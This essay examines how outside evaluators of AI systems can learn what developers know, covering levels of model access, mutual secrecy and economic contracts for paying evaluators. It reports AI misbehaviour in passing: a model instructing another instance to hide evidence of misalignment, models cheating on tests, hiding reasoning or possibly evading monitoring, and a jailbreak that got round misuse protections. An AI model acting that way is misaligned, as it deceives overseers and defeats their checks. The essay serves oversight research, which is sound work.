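# How outside evaluators of AI systems are motivated to learn what the developers know

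## What developers know about their systems and outsiders do not

In third-party evaluation of AI, a person or body outside the company that trained a model tests the model or reviews the company's claims about its safety. Evaluators include government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and private organisations, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI cite the results when they tell governments and customers that a model is safe enough to release. But the developer knows relevant facts about the model that the evaluator does not, a problem called information asymmetry. The developer trained the model, ran its own tests on it, and decides how much of that record the evaluator sees.

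Apollo Research and AISI had a week or less to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators in that position mostly send the model questions and read its answers, while the developer can draw on months of its own training records and test results. Apollo found low rates of deception but was unsure how to interpret them. The model could have been honest, it could have memorised similar tests, or it could have recognised that it was being tested and behaved accordingly. Charnock and colleagues think that full internal reports and transcripts could help to separate these explanations, but evaluators see those only if the developer shares them.

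### The kinds of private knowledge

Companies usually say little about their training data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers. The report cites research in which filtering the data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. An evaluator who knew what a developer had filtered out, and how much had slipped through, would know what to test most closely. Knowing the training data can also change how an evaluator interprets a test result. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code. The drawing looks less impressive given that a public forum collects TikZ drawings of animals, which may well have been in the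 training data.

Training methods matter because they affect how far an evaluator can trust what the model writes. If a developer penalises a model for reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the behaviour. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on the developer to tell them whether it trained a model this way. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it published a list of the OpenAI statements its conclusions relied on. OpenAI said, among other things, that there had been no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results, and that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true and had not verified any of them. The list is a useful guide to what an evaluator needs from a developer, because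 METR's argument would have been incomplete if any item were missing.

In one of the statements, OpenAI said that the capabilities METR had measured were in line with the growth in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. This mattered because METR's claims about the following six months relied on extrapolating a trend in the length of task that models can complete. The extrapolation works only if there is no unusually large jump in compute or algorithmic breakthrough, and the developer is much better placed than METR to see one coming. METR also had to allow for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release, whereas OpenAI could have looked up when any such use began.

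A developer holds many versions of a model, including checkpoints saved during training and "helpful-only" versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. When the public version declines to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or has been trained to refuse. Testing a helpful-only version would do much to settle the question. Bucknall and colleagues also worry that a developer has some incentive to submit one version for testing and sell another. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would let outsiders check that the version tested is the version sold without learning anything about how the model works.

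Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often withhold the raw text from customers. Evaluators want this text because they can use it to tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing or deliberately underperforming.

Developers also know what happens inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer might deploy some dangerous systems only internally, and testing public products will not reveal those. Incidents during internal use can be very informative. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR knew about them because OpenAI chose to report them. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring complete records of internal activity, including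 chains of thought. Outsiders cannot produce a substitute for such records.

Safeguards are hard to judge from outside because they keep changing up to the day of release. AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that got round OpenAI's protections against misuse in cyberattacks. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix. Outsiders had to rely on that assurance because AISI was unable to test the final configuration properly, a problem that Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticised.

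Developers are not clearly better than outside evaluators at elicitation (getting a model to show its full ability), though one would expect them to be, since it is partly a craft. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person somewhat under an hour. With METR's own scaffold, the estimate was 2 hours and 42 minutes. The comparison was rough because the two sets of tasks differed, and METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for other kinds of work. METR still could not rule out that OpenAI had a better technique, so it asked, and OpenAI said that it had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically.

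### What developers do not know either

An evaluator who learned all of this would know what the developer knows, but the developer may still be far from fully understanding the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats information asymmetries and gaps in the science as separate categories, and disclosure does not fill the scientific gaps.

Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a limited ability to anticipate the risks of their own systems, and that groupthink and deadlines limit it further. They cite tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers fixed before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that although internal teams have the deepest technical access, external researchers and ordinary users often observe behaviour that never comes up in controlled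 testing.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade the monitoring. A developer looking at clean logs also can't tell from them alone whether the model behaved well or evaded the monitoring. METR thinks that checking which explanation is right requires deep access to internal systems, but nobody has shown that such access would be enough.

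### Kinds and levels of access

Evaluators classify access to a model by how much of its internals they can see or use. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited access to the internals, such as seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or training the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals, including the activations (the values the model computes while producing an answer) and the gradients (the values used in training to adjust the model).

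The term "black-box access" can mislead because it can include far more than a customer gets. Charnock and colleagues apply it to helpful-only versions and raw reasoning, since the evaluator is still only sending inputs and reading what comes back. By their classification, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had a "railfree" version as well as the final one, along with raw reasoning. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, usually the kind available to the public.

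Later experiments have measured the statistical and practical gains from deeper access. Word probabilities, for example, let an evaluator estimate a success rate directly instead of asking the same question many times. They also let a skilled evaluator work out parts of the model's architecture, which partly explains why developers hesitate to share them.

Access to documents and people is separate from access to the model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see governance records and how compute is allocated, and to interview staff. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which looks at the same problem in legal disputes, lists seven sources of asymmetry, including documentation, logs and infrastructure. It also warns that access to the model and its data is not enough to establish how a system behaves. Documents cannot replace model access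 either. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which is very hard to find through queries even with the full training dataset.

They combine model access, information and time into three proposed access levels. Each level includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
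|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and the ability to switch safety filters off | Topics included in and excluded from the training data; system prompt; assertions about internal test results; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: further training on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
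| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, full access to the filters | Detailed contents of datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; rules for employee access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that hang on the result |

The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which treats it as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues describe time frames ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. The longest appears to be hypothetical, because they found no company that had given evaluators more than 20. The week given for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls short of even AL1. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and a large set of documents is of little use to them because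 they cannot finish reading it.

Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 today. They also say nobody had yet piloted white-box access for outside evaluators on a closed model. Both judgements are based on public information, and companies may have granted more access privately.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much an auditor has to take on trust. AAL-1 describes the best of current practice, and AAL-2 involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet.

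### Secrets on both sides

So far the developer has been the only party with something to hide. Evaluators have secrets too, and Bucknall and colleagues set out the resulting conflict formally. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information that each of them holds. Each has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ and $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each may also require something from the other for the evaluation to go ahead: $R_E \subset I_M$ is what the evaluator needs from the owner, and $R_M \subset I_E$ is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if

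$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset,$$

which says that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to keep private. The same goes for the reverse case, $P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$. When both overlaps are nonempty, the two sides have a mutual privacy problem. "Information" here is broad. It covers access to models and datasets, and also assurances, such as the assurance that what the owner has handed over is accurate.

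Owners and evaluators of AI systems both have secrets to protect. An owner's weights, architecture and training methods are valuable to competitors, and some owners may also prefer to keep their datasets opaque as a defence against copyright claims. The evaluator's main secret is its unpublished test questions. If these get into training data, the next model's score will partly measure memory. The owner does not particularly need to read the questions, but it does want to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds and keeping confidential material safe. The obvious way to check is to monitor the evaluation, which would reveal the questions. Evaluations usually run through an interface on the owner's servers, so the owner can log everything, and the evaluator has to trust that it does not.

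Knowing how a test works can be enough to defeat it, even without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars recognised the conditions of the official test and ran their emission controls properly only during it.

There is a decent argument against evaluators keeping so much about their methods secret from developers. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's models, the company said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. This seems right for tests of maximum ability, where clumsy elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead tell evaluators more about the model, and that some wasted effort is justified by the independence it preserves. That answers much of the objection if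 the developer agrees to share more, but under voluntary arrangements it can reject an evaluator's terms and withdraw without penalty. Technical methods that would protect both sides' secrets are at an early stage.

### Four conditions for closing the gap

An outside evaluation can tell the public something it could not otherwise know only if the evaluator can see the evidence, has the skill to interpret it, is free to report the findings, and gains something from looking. Access meets only the first of these conditions. An evaluator with complete white-box access, working in the developer's office, could still lack the other three.

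Skill is the least discussed of these. METR had generous access to GPT-5.6 Sol by current standards, but the model cheated on its tests so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time) of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered neither number robust and relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Buck, a forum author at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts, as METR's tests do, and analysing evidence produced by others. He suspects that these require quite different skills, and that developers will generate most of the relevant facts. If so, evaluators who are excellent at running tests may be poorly prepared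 to analyse developers' evidence, which would be the larger part of their job.

Outside evaluators' freedom to report what they find depends on law and contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models without an agreement risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Those who sign an agreement face other limits. For example, OpenAI could legally block any of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that relied on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

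An evaluator also has to decide what to say about evidence it never saw. Buck points out that if the evaluator gives its best guess, a developer with something bad to hide does better by staying silent. If it assumes the worst, insiders may dismiss it as ignorant. AI Lab Watch, a site that scores AI companies on safety, rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind told others that they found the ratings less credible because of this.

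Investigation takes time and money, and outsiders cannot easily observe how hard an evaluator has tried, so an evaluator may put in less effort than it agreed to. Economists call this moral hazard. Dependence on the developer makes it worse, since an evaluator that discovers something unwelcome can lose future access. METR is unusually open about this pressure in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stands by its conclusions, but says that the need for good working relationships affected which redactions it objected to, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Buck thinks Redwood is mostly free of this pressure, because it depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them, though the loss would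 hurt.

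## Economic models of paying an evaluator to investigate

Economists study moral hazard with principal-agent models, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully observe. The agent usually produces something the principal can count, such as sales, but an evaluator produces information. A government that hires an evaluator does not see how hard the evaluator looked or everything it found.

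*Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) models an expert who first gathers information and then acts on it, and a principal who has to motivate both steps with a single payment scheme. Pay that is generous enough to make the expert study a question can also change which answer he wants to give. If a government pays an evaluator well for finding dangers, for example, the evaluator will look harder but will also be tempted to exaggerate.

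### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. An evaluator can pay 40, in any unit of money, to investigate and learn for certain whether it is. The evaluator then declares the system safe or dangerous, and everyone later finds out whether it was right. It wants only to maximise its expected profit.

A flat fee gives this evaluator no reason to investigate. If the fee is 100 and investigating costs 40, the evaluator keeps 60 after investigating and 100 after doing nothing. Raising the fee to 1,000 doesn't help, because investigating still leaves the evaluator 40 worse off.

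The government could instead pay a bonus $B$ for a correct verdict. The trouble is that an evaluator can say "safe" without looking and be right 90% of the time. It will investigate only if

$$B - 40 \ge 0.9B,$$

which means that the bonus must be at least 400. Since an evaluator that investigates is always right, the government always pays the 400, and the evaluator makes a profit of 360 on work that costs 40. Most of the money rewards the evaluator for something it could have got right without trying.

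A cheaper contract pays 400 only when the evaluator reports a danger that later turns out to be real. An evaluator that investigates now collects the bounty one time in ten, so the expected payout falls from 400 to 40, which just covers the cost. Saying "safe" without looking earns nothing. But the evaluator could also say "dangerous" without looking and collect 400 one time in ten for no effort. To remove that temptation, the government has to fine it for false alarms. The fine $F$ must satisfy

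$$0.1 \times 400 - 0.9F \le 0,$$

so a false alarm must cost the evaluator at least 44.4.

Fines are awkward in practice because a small non-profit may be unable to pay them, and a government might not want to punish warnings at all. Economists use the term "limited liability" for contracts that can never leave the agent owing money. The government can meet this condition by paying 400 for a confirmed danger and 44.4 for a confirmed "safe" verdict. Guessing "danger" and guessing "safe" then each earn 40 on average, as does investigating, after costs. The expected payout for investigating is 80, which is twice the cost of the work but a fifth of what the government would have to pay if it offered the same bonus for any correct verdict.

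These differences affect which investigations are worth paying for. Suppose the government would allow the release if it learned nothing. Investigating then prevents a dangerous release one time in ten, so an expected payout of 400 is worthwhile only if such a release would cause more than 4,000 in damage. If the expected payout is 80, the damage only has to exceed 800.

So far the evaluator has had access good enough to learn the truth. Suppose that weak access lets it catch only 30% of dangerous systems, at the same cost and with no false alarms. Investigating now raises its chance of a correct verdict from 90% to just 93%, and the bonus has to be large enough for those three percentage points to be worth 40. In general, if $q$ is the probability of danger, $d$ the share of dangers the evaluator would catch, and $c$ the cost of looking, the bonus must satisfy

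$$B \ge \frac{c}{q\,d}.$$

With the numbers here, that is about 1,333.

| Contract | Payments needed with full access | Expected payout | Payments needed if access catches 30% of dangers | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for any correct verdict | 400 | 400 | 1,333 | 1,240 |
| Bounty for a confirmed danger, fine for a false alarm | 400, with a fine of 44.4 | 40 | 1,333, with a fine of 148 | 40 |
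| Bounty for a confirmed danger, smaller payment for confirmed safety, no fines | 400 and 44.4 | 80 | 1,333 and 148 | 173 |

Access and reward therefore partly substitute for each other. A developer that opens its systems to an evaluator makes the evaluator less expensive to motivate. If good documentation cut the cost of an investigation to 20, for example, every figure in the table would halve. But a larger bonus makes the evaluator investigate without improving its access. With weak access, it still misses 70% of dangerous systems, and a system that has passed its tests still has about a 7% chance of being dangerous. Full access isn't enough either, because an evaluator on a flat fee has no financial reason to use it.

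The formula also shows why rare dangers are expensive to look for. If only one system in a hundred is dangerous, the bonus for a correct verdict has to be 4,000 even with full access. The bounty with fines still costs the government 40 on average, but the evaluator collects its 4,000 only once in a hundred investigations and pays for the other 99 itself. The calculation assumes that the evaluator doesn't mind this risk, but a real organisation with salaries to pay would want more money to compensate for it.

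### Finding out whether the verdict was right

All of these contracts except the flat fee depend on later comparing the evaluator's verdict with the truth, which may never be known in AI evaluation. If the government blocks a release after a "dangerous" verdict, nobody may ever learn whether the system would have done harm. If the system is released after a "safe" verdict, any harm may take years to appear, or investigators may never trace it to the system. Even if a catastrophe proved the verdict wrong, withholding the evaluator's bonus would do little to make up for the harm.

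Even a modest amount of noise can make a contract ineffective. Suppose the evaluator again has full access, but only half of dangerous systems ever cause visible harm, while the rest look safe indefinitely. An evaluator that has discovered a danger now has a 50% chance of looking right whether it says "dangerous" or "safe". Knowing the truth doesn't improve its chance of earning a bonus for a correct verdict, so no such bonus, however large, would make it investigate. The bounty still works, but it has to rise from 400 to about 844, with a fine of 44.4 for apparent false alarms. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) examines more generally what a principal can motivate an expert to learn when the contract can depend only on a noisy or partial version of the truth.

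The problem doesn't arise for dangers that the evaluator can demonstrate. If an evaluator finds a prompt that defeats a system's safeguards, the government can confirm the finding by running the prompt, without waiting for an accident. This is an argument for paying bounties for such findings. It doesn't apply to findings that a system is safe, because no single demonstration can establish safety, and it applies poorly to a tendency that a system shows only when it detects no signs of testing.

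A government can pay an evaluator for effort without waiting for the truth about a system to emerge, but I expect the ways of doing this to supplement payment based on the truth, not fully replace it. The government could include systems with deliberately planted faults among those it sends for evaluation and check whether the evaluator finds them. Someone would have to build faulty systems that the evaluator could not recognise as tests. The government could also hire several evaluators and pay each according to how its report compares with the others. But if they all have the same weak access, they can all report "safe" without investigating, and their reports will agree perfectly.

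### Scoring rules and robust contracts

A bare verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" also hides how sure the evaluator is. Scoring rules deal with this by letting an expert report a probability and paying according to the report and what then happens. The quadratic rule, for instance, pays

$$K\left[1-(r-x)^2\right],$$

where $r$ is the reported probability of danger, $x$ is 1 if the system turns out to be dangerous and 0 if it doesn't, and $K$ sets the scale of the payment. The rule is strictly proper, which means that an expert maximises its expected pay only by reporting what it really believes.

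The same rule rewards learning. An evaluator that believes the probability is $p$, and reports it, expects to earn $K[1-p(1-p)]$. In the worked example, an evaluator that doesn't investigate reports 10% and expects $0.91K$. With full access it learns the truth and earns $K$. The gain is $0.09K$, so $K$ must be at least 444 to cover the cost of 40. If access catches only 30% of dangers, $K$ must be nearly 1,600. That is more than the 1,333 needed for a simple correct-verdict bonus, but the government gets a more informative report. After a clean set of tests, the evaluator does best to report "about 7%", whereas under the simpler contract it would report "safe".

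A strictly proper scoring rule guarantees honesty at any scale $K$, but it guarantees effort only if $K is large enough. Carroll observes in *Robust Incentives for Effort* that most research on scoring rules and prediction markets deals with getting people to report what they already know rather than motivating them to learn more. An exception is *Incentive contracts and strictly proper scoring rules*, which gives conditions under which a decision maker can use such a rule to make an expert gather as much information as the decision maker wants.

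Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, made the problem harder by supposing that the principal doesn't know how good the expert is. The forecaster can buy extra precision at a constant cost per unit, and the principal can't verify the cost or the precision. One remedy is self-screening, where the principal offers a menu of contracts designed so that good and bad forecasters choose different ones. Another is to make forecasters compete, which Osband found tends to be much more valuable. This is discouraging for AI evaluation to the extent that few organisations have the skill and access to compete. Osband also assumes that the principal wants an accurate forecast, whereas a developer hiring an evaluator may want a favourable one, in which case evaluators may compete to provide that instead.

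The calculations above also assume the government knows that investigating costs 40 and reveals the truth. In practice the evaluator may know of shortcuts that the government doesn't. Carroll judges a contract by the worst result it could produce, given the little the principal knows. He illustrates this with ordinary production. Suppose the principal knows that the agent can produce an expected output of 90 at a cost of 10, and offers the agent a third of the output. The agent can earn $90/3 - 10 = 20$ with the known method, so it will choose an unforeseen one only if that also earns it at least 20. The principal keeps two thirds of the output, which is at least twice what the agent earns, and so is sure of at least 40 on average whatever methods the agent has.

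One way to pay an expert for information is to let the expert's report determine the decision and pay the expert a share of how well the decision turns out. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) studies the case where payments cannot go below zero and the truth comes out afterwards. Under the contract with the best guarantee, the expert names the best decision overall, which the principal follows, and also the best decision from a shorter list, which determines the pay. If the real choices were to release a system, release it with extra safeguards or delay it, the shorter list might contain only release and delay. The expert would then earn a share of what whichever of those two they named would have yielded, plus or minus an amount that depends on the true state of the world. Using the shorter list can let the principal set those amounts lower without any payment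 falling below zero.

Paying a share of the result suits a consultant who advises on which product to sell, but it is harder to apply to AI safety. The benefit of stopping a dangerous release is harm that the public avoids, which produces no money to share with the evaluator. If the developer instead pays the evaluator a share of its profits, the evaluator gains from releases but bears little of the harm they cause.

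### Motives other than payment by result

Experts may also investigate because they care about the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), examines how this motive depends on who has the right to decide. In the model, a principal and an agent can each spend effort to learn which project is best, and they may prefer different projects. Let $E$ be the probability that the principal becomes informed, $b$ the agent's benefit from its own favourite project, and $\beta$ the fraction of that benefit it expects when the principal chooses. If the principal has the right to decide, the agent's knowledge matters only when the principal has learned nothing, so the agent's return on becoming informed is $(1-E)b$. If the agent has the right to decide, the return is $(1-\beta E)b$, which is larger whenever their interests differ. With $E = 0.6$ and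 $\beta = 0.5$, giving the agent the right to decide raises its return from $0.4b$ to $0.7b$.

Most outside evaluators only advise, and the developer knows more than they do and can overrule them. In this model, those are the conditions under which an adviser has the least reason to learn. The power to block a release would give evaluators more reason to learn, but they would use it according to their own preferences, which might be far more or far less cautious than the public's. It also wouldn't motivate an evaluator that doesn't care whether the system is released. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) continues this line of work by studying when a principal should delegate to someone with different preferences to encourage learning.

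Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, explained why it can be better to hire two opposing advocates than one neutral investigator. In their model, the principal can tie pay only to the final decision. A neutral investigator who works hard may find strong evidence on both sides, which cancels out and leaves the decision unchanged. An investigator who did no work would produce the same decision, so the principal cannot reward the hard-working investigator without also rewarding the idle one. Two advocates are easier to motivate because each is paid for moving the decision toward its own side.

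In AI, the developer's own staff could argue that a system is safe while an outside team is paid for showing that it isn't. Each side would have an incentive to hide evidence that hurts its case, so the arrangement relies on the opponent to find it. The developer's staff can search all of the company's records, but an outside team with black-box access can't, so the evidence for release would be more complete than the evidence against it. Advocacy therefore seems to need equal access more than neutral evaluation does.

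Disagreement can motivate an evaluator to investigate without any difference in pay. Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) compares advisers who want the same outcome as the decision maker but start from different beliefs about the facts. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker has more reason to collect evidence, because the adviser expects it, on average, to change the decision maker's mind. The adviser also knows that the decision maker may suspect an adviser who presents no evidence of hiding something. An evaluator who thinks a system is probably dangerous could therefore be a good choice for a government that thinks it is probably safe. But the same adviser is also more likely to withhold evidence that supports the decision maker's original view. Disagreement therefore helps only up to a point, and nobody has measured where AI evaluators fall relative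 to that point.

In all three of these models, the evaluator has more reason to learn. Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) considers whether a financial auditor will report what it learns. It defines the quality of an audit as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Learning a client's systems is expensive, and the knowledge is of little use elsewhere. An auditor that already has it can do next year's audit more cheaply than any newcomer, so it can charge above its own costs and still keep the job. It would lose that future income if the client dismissed it, so it has a reason not to report a problem it discovers. DeAngelo argued that large auditors are less likely to hide problems, because covering up for one client puts their income from all the others at risk.

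DeAngelo's reasoning suggests a drawback to closing the information gap by bringing evaluators inside AI companies. An embedded evaluator that spends a year learning a developer's tools and records gets better at discovering problems, but it also has more to lose if the developer stops working with it. Having many clients would make an evaluator less dependent on each one, but only a few companies build the most capable systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that outside evaluation usually happens when a developer opts in or pays for it, so the developer controls the terms. One remedy that follows from DeAngelo's reasoning is to break the link between an auditor's findings and its future work, which is roughly what a field trial with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, later attempted. The reasoning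 applies less to an evaluator with independent funding, although it can still lose its access.

### Rewarding auditors when developers respond

In the worked example, the probability of danger is fixed at 10% whatever the evaluator does. But a developer that expects a careful audit may behave more safely, and *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that this can reverse the ranking of the contracts. The paper models a regulatory market, in which governments set safety targets and AI companies have to hire private regulators to show that they meet the targets. The journal version (Bova et al., 2024) calls these regulators auditors.

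Each auditor first chooses to be high or low quality. High quality costs 1 more. In the main scenario, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a low-quality auditor never does. The government cannot tell which kind an auditor is, but AI companies can, and they watch what the auditor does before deciding whether to develop their systems safely. An unsafe company works faster and usually wins the race to market, but it risks a disaster, and if an auditor catches it, it is slowed to half the speed of a safe company. The interesting cases are in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe.

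They compare two ways for the government to spend 1.2 per company. Under a "bounty" the auditor receives the money for catching an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive it receives the money by default and loses it if it lets unsafe behaviour through. Filling in their payoff formulas with these numbers gives the auditor's profit:

| Behaviour of the companies | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
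|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is of high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

As the last row shows, when companies adapt to the auditor, a good auditor deters the behaviour that the bounty pays it to catch. It then has nobody to catch, loses what it invested in becoming good, and would have done better to stay bad. The vigilant incentive pays the good auditor for the deterrence and gives the bad one nothing. If a bad auditor never catches anyone, the government only needs to pay slightly more than the extra cost of being good.

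Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that gradually copy successful strategies. Under bounties, auditors stopped maintaining quality and companies behaved as if there were no auditors. Vigilant incentives did much better but did not produce good auditors everywhere, and the other rows of the table show why. If companies drift towards always being safe, auditors can save money by getting worse, and unsafe behaviour then returns. If companies are always unsafe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to sustain a good auditor; the paper's formulas imply that it would have to exceed about 2.8. Bova and colleagues advise against very large payments in most cases, because auditors would keep slowing companies down even where the risks are too low to justify it.

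A bounty is the cheapest arrangement in the worked example, but whether it suits AI depends on whether the developer chose the danger. If a developer is cutting corners on purpose and can see how good its auditor is, the deterrence argument applies, and a bounty is useless because a good auditor would have nothing to find. If the danger is an ability or tendency that the developer has not noticed in its own system, hiring a good auditor does not prevent it, and a bounty can still pay. Real systems can have both kinds of problem, which is a reason to combine a payment for competent work with some reward for demonstrated findings. Bova and colleagues would be wary even of this combination, because they warn that bounties encourage auditors to exaggerate, and that a reputation system amounts to a bounty if it gives most credit to whoever catches companies behaving badly.

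The vigilant incentive requires somebody to discover what the auditor missed, so the government must be able to monitor AI companies independently, and a government that is good at this has less need of private auditors. Auditors may also be reluctant to enter a business in which one failure could ruin them. In the journal version, the benefits are smaller with about ten AI companies, which is closer to the number at the frontier, than with 50. The results also depend on numbers that nobody knows. When Bova and colleagues assumed an average disaster risk of 50% and a fourfold increase in development speed from skipping safety, the result in their illustration was mostly overregulation. Counting harm to the public that companies do not bear made regulatory markets look much better.

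### Simulating an evaluator that sells to developers

In Bova's model, a government provides the auditors' incentives. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen when an evaluator earns money from the companies it ranks. The simulation runs for 40 rounds and includes six AI companies, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, the media, several kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. Simple rules determine the companies' decisions in some runs, and a language model makes them in others.

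To represent evaluator capture, they let each company pay to submit several versions of its system and publish the best score. Some noise affects every test, so the best of many tries overstates the system's quality. Dave and colleagues approximate the expected best of $N$ tries as

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N},$$

where $\mu$ is the true score and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. For ten tries this gives an exaggeration of about $2.1\sigma$ (the exact value for normally distributed noise is nearer $1.5\sigma$). Paying companies also get early information about how new benchmarks award credit. The idea has a real precedent: Meta privately tested 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

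In 30 rule-based runs, capture raised a standard index of market concentration by 0.041, though a difference of that size could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.20$). In the only two runs with a language model, concentration fell by 0.029. Dave and colleagues say that neither effect is established. In both language-model runs, capture widened the gap between published scores and how well the systems served customers, by 0.011 and 0.008. Publishing the best of several tries would be expected to widen this gap, but two runs are too few to establish much more than the direction of the effect. The language-model runs also left out the usual reporting delay, which gives capture its largest possible effect.

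A larger sample would show whether the effect is positive or negative, but the simulation would still omit most of what matters for safety evaluation. The simulated evaluator never decides how hard to investigate and has no reputation to lose, and the simulated companies have no internal test results that an evaluator could ask to see. The simulation is therefore better evidence about leaderboards than about an evaluator trying to learn what a developer knows.

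### Paying for a second look

A government can check an evaluator's work without repeating all of it, by looking at a cheap signal first and paying for a thorough check only when the signal seems to warrant one. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) and *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) analyse contracts of this kind. Their principal is a customer who buys work from an AI provider and worries that the provider has secretly used a cheaper system. The customer might compile a piece of code, which costs almost nothing, and then decide whether to hire a programmer to read it.

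Inspecting work can cost as much as the customer and provider would together gain from it. In one example, good work costs the provider 1 and is worth 2 to the customer, while bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing. The cheap signal is useless, and an inspection costs 1. The customer has to pay 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which uses up the whole value of the work. If the two sides could trust each other, they could share a gain of 1.

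Random inspection seems to solve this. The customer could inspect one job in ten and pay 10 if the inspected work is good. The provider still expects 1, but inspections cost 0.1 on average, so the customer keeps 0.9. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 leaves 0.99. Rarer inspections with larger payments always leave the customer slightly more, so no best contract exists. Garbuz and colleagues regard this as a sign that the model allows something unrealistic. A best contract does exist if the customer cannot commit in advance to how often it will inspect, or if payment after an inspection can never be higher than payment without one.

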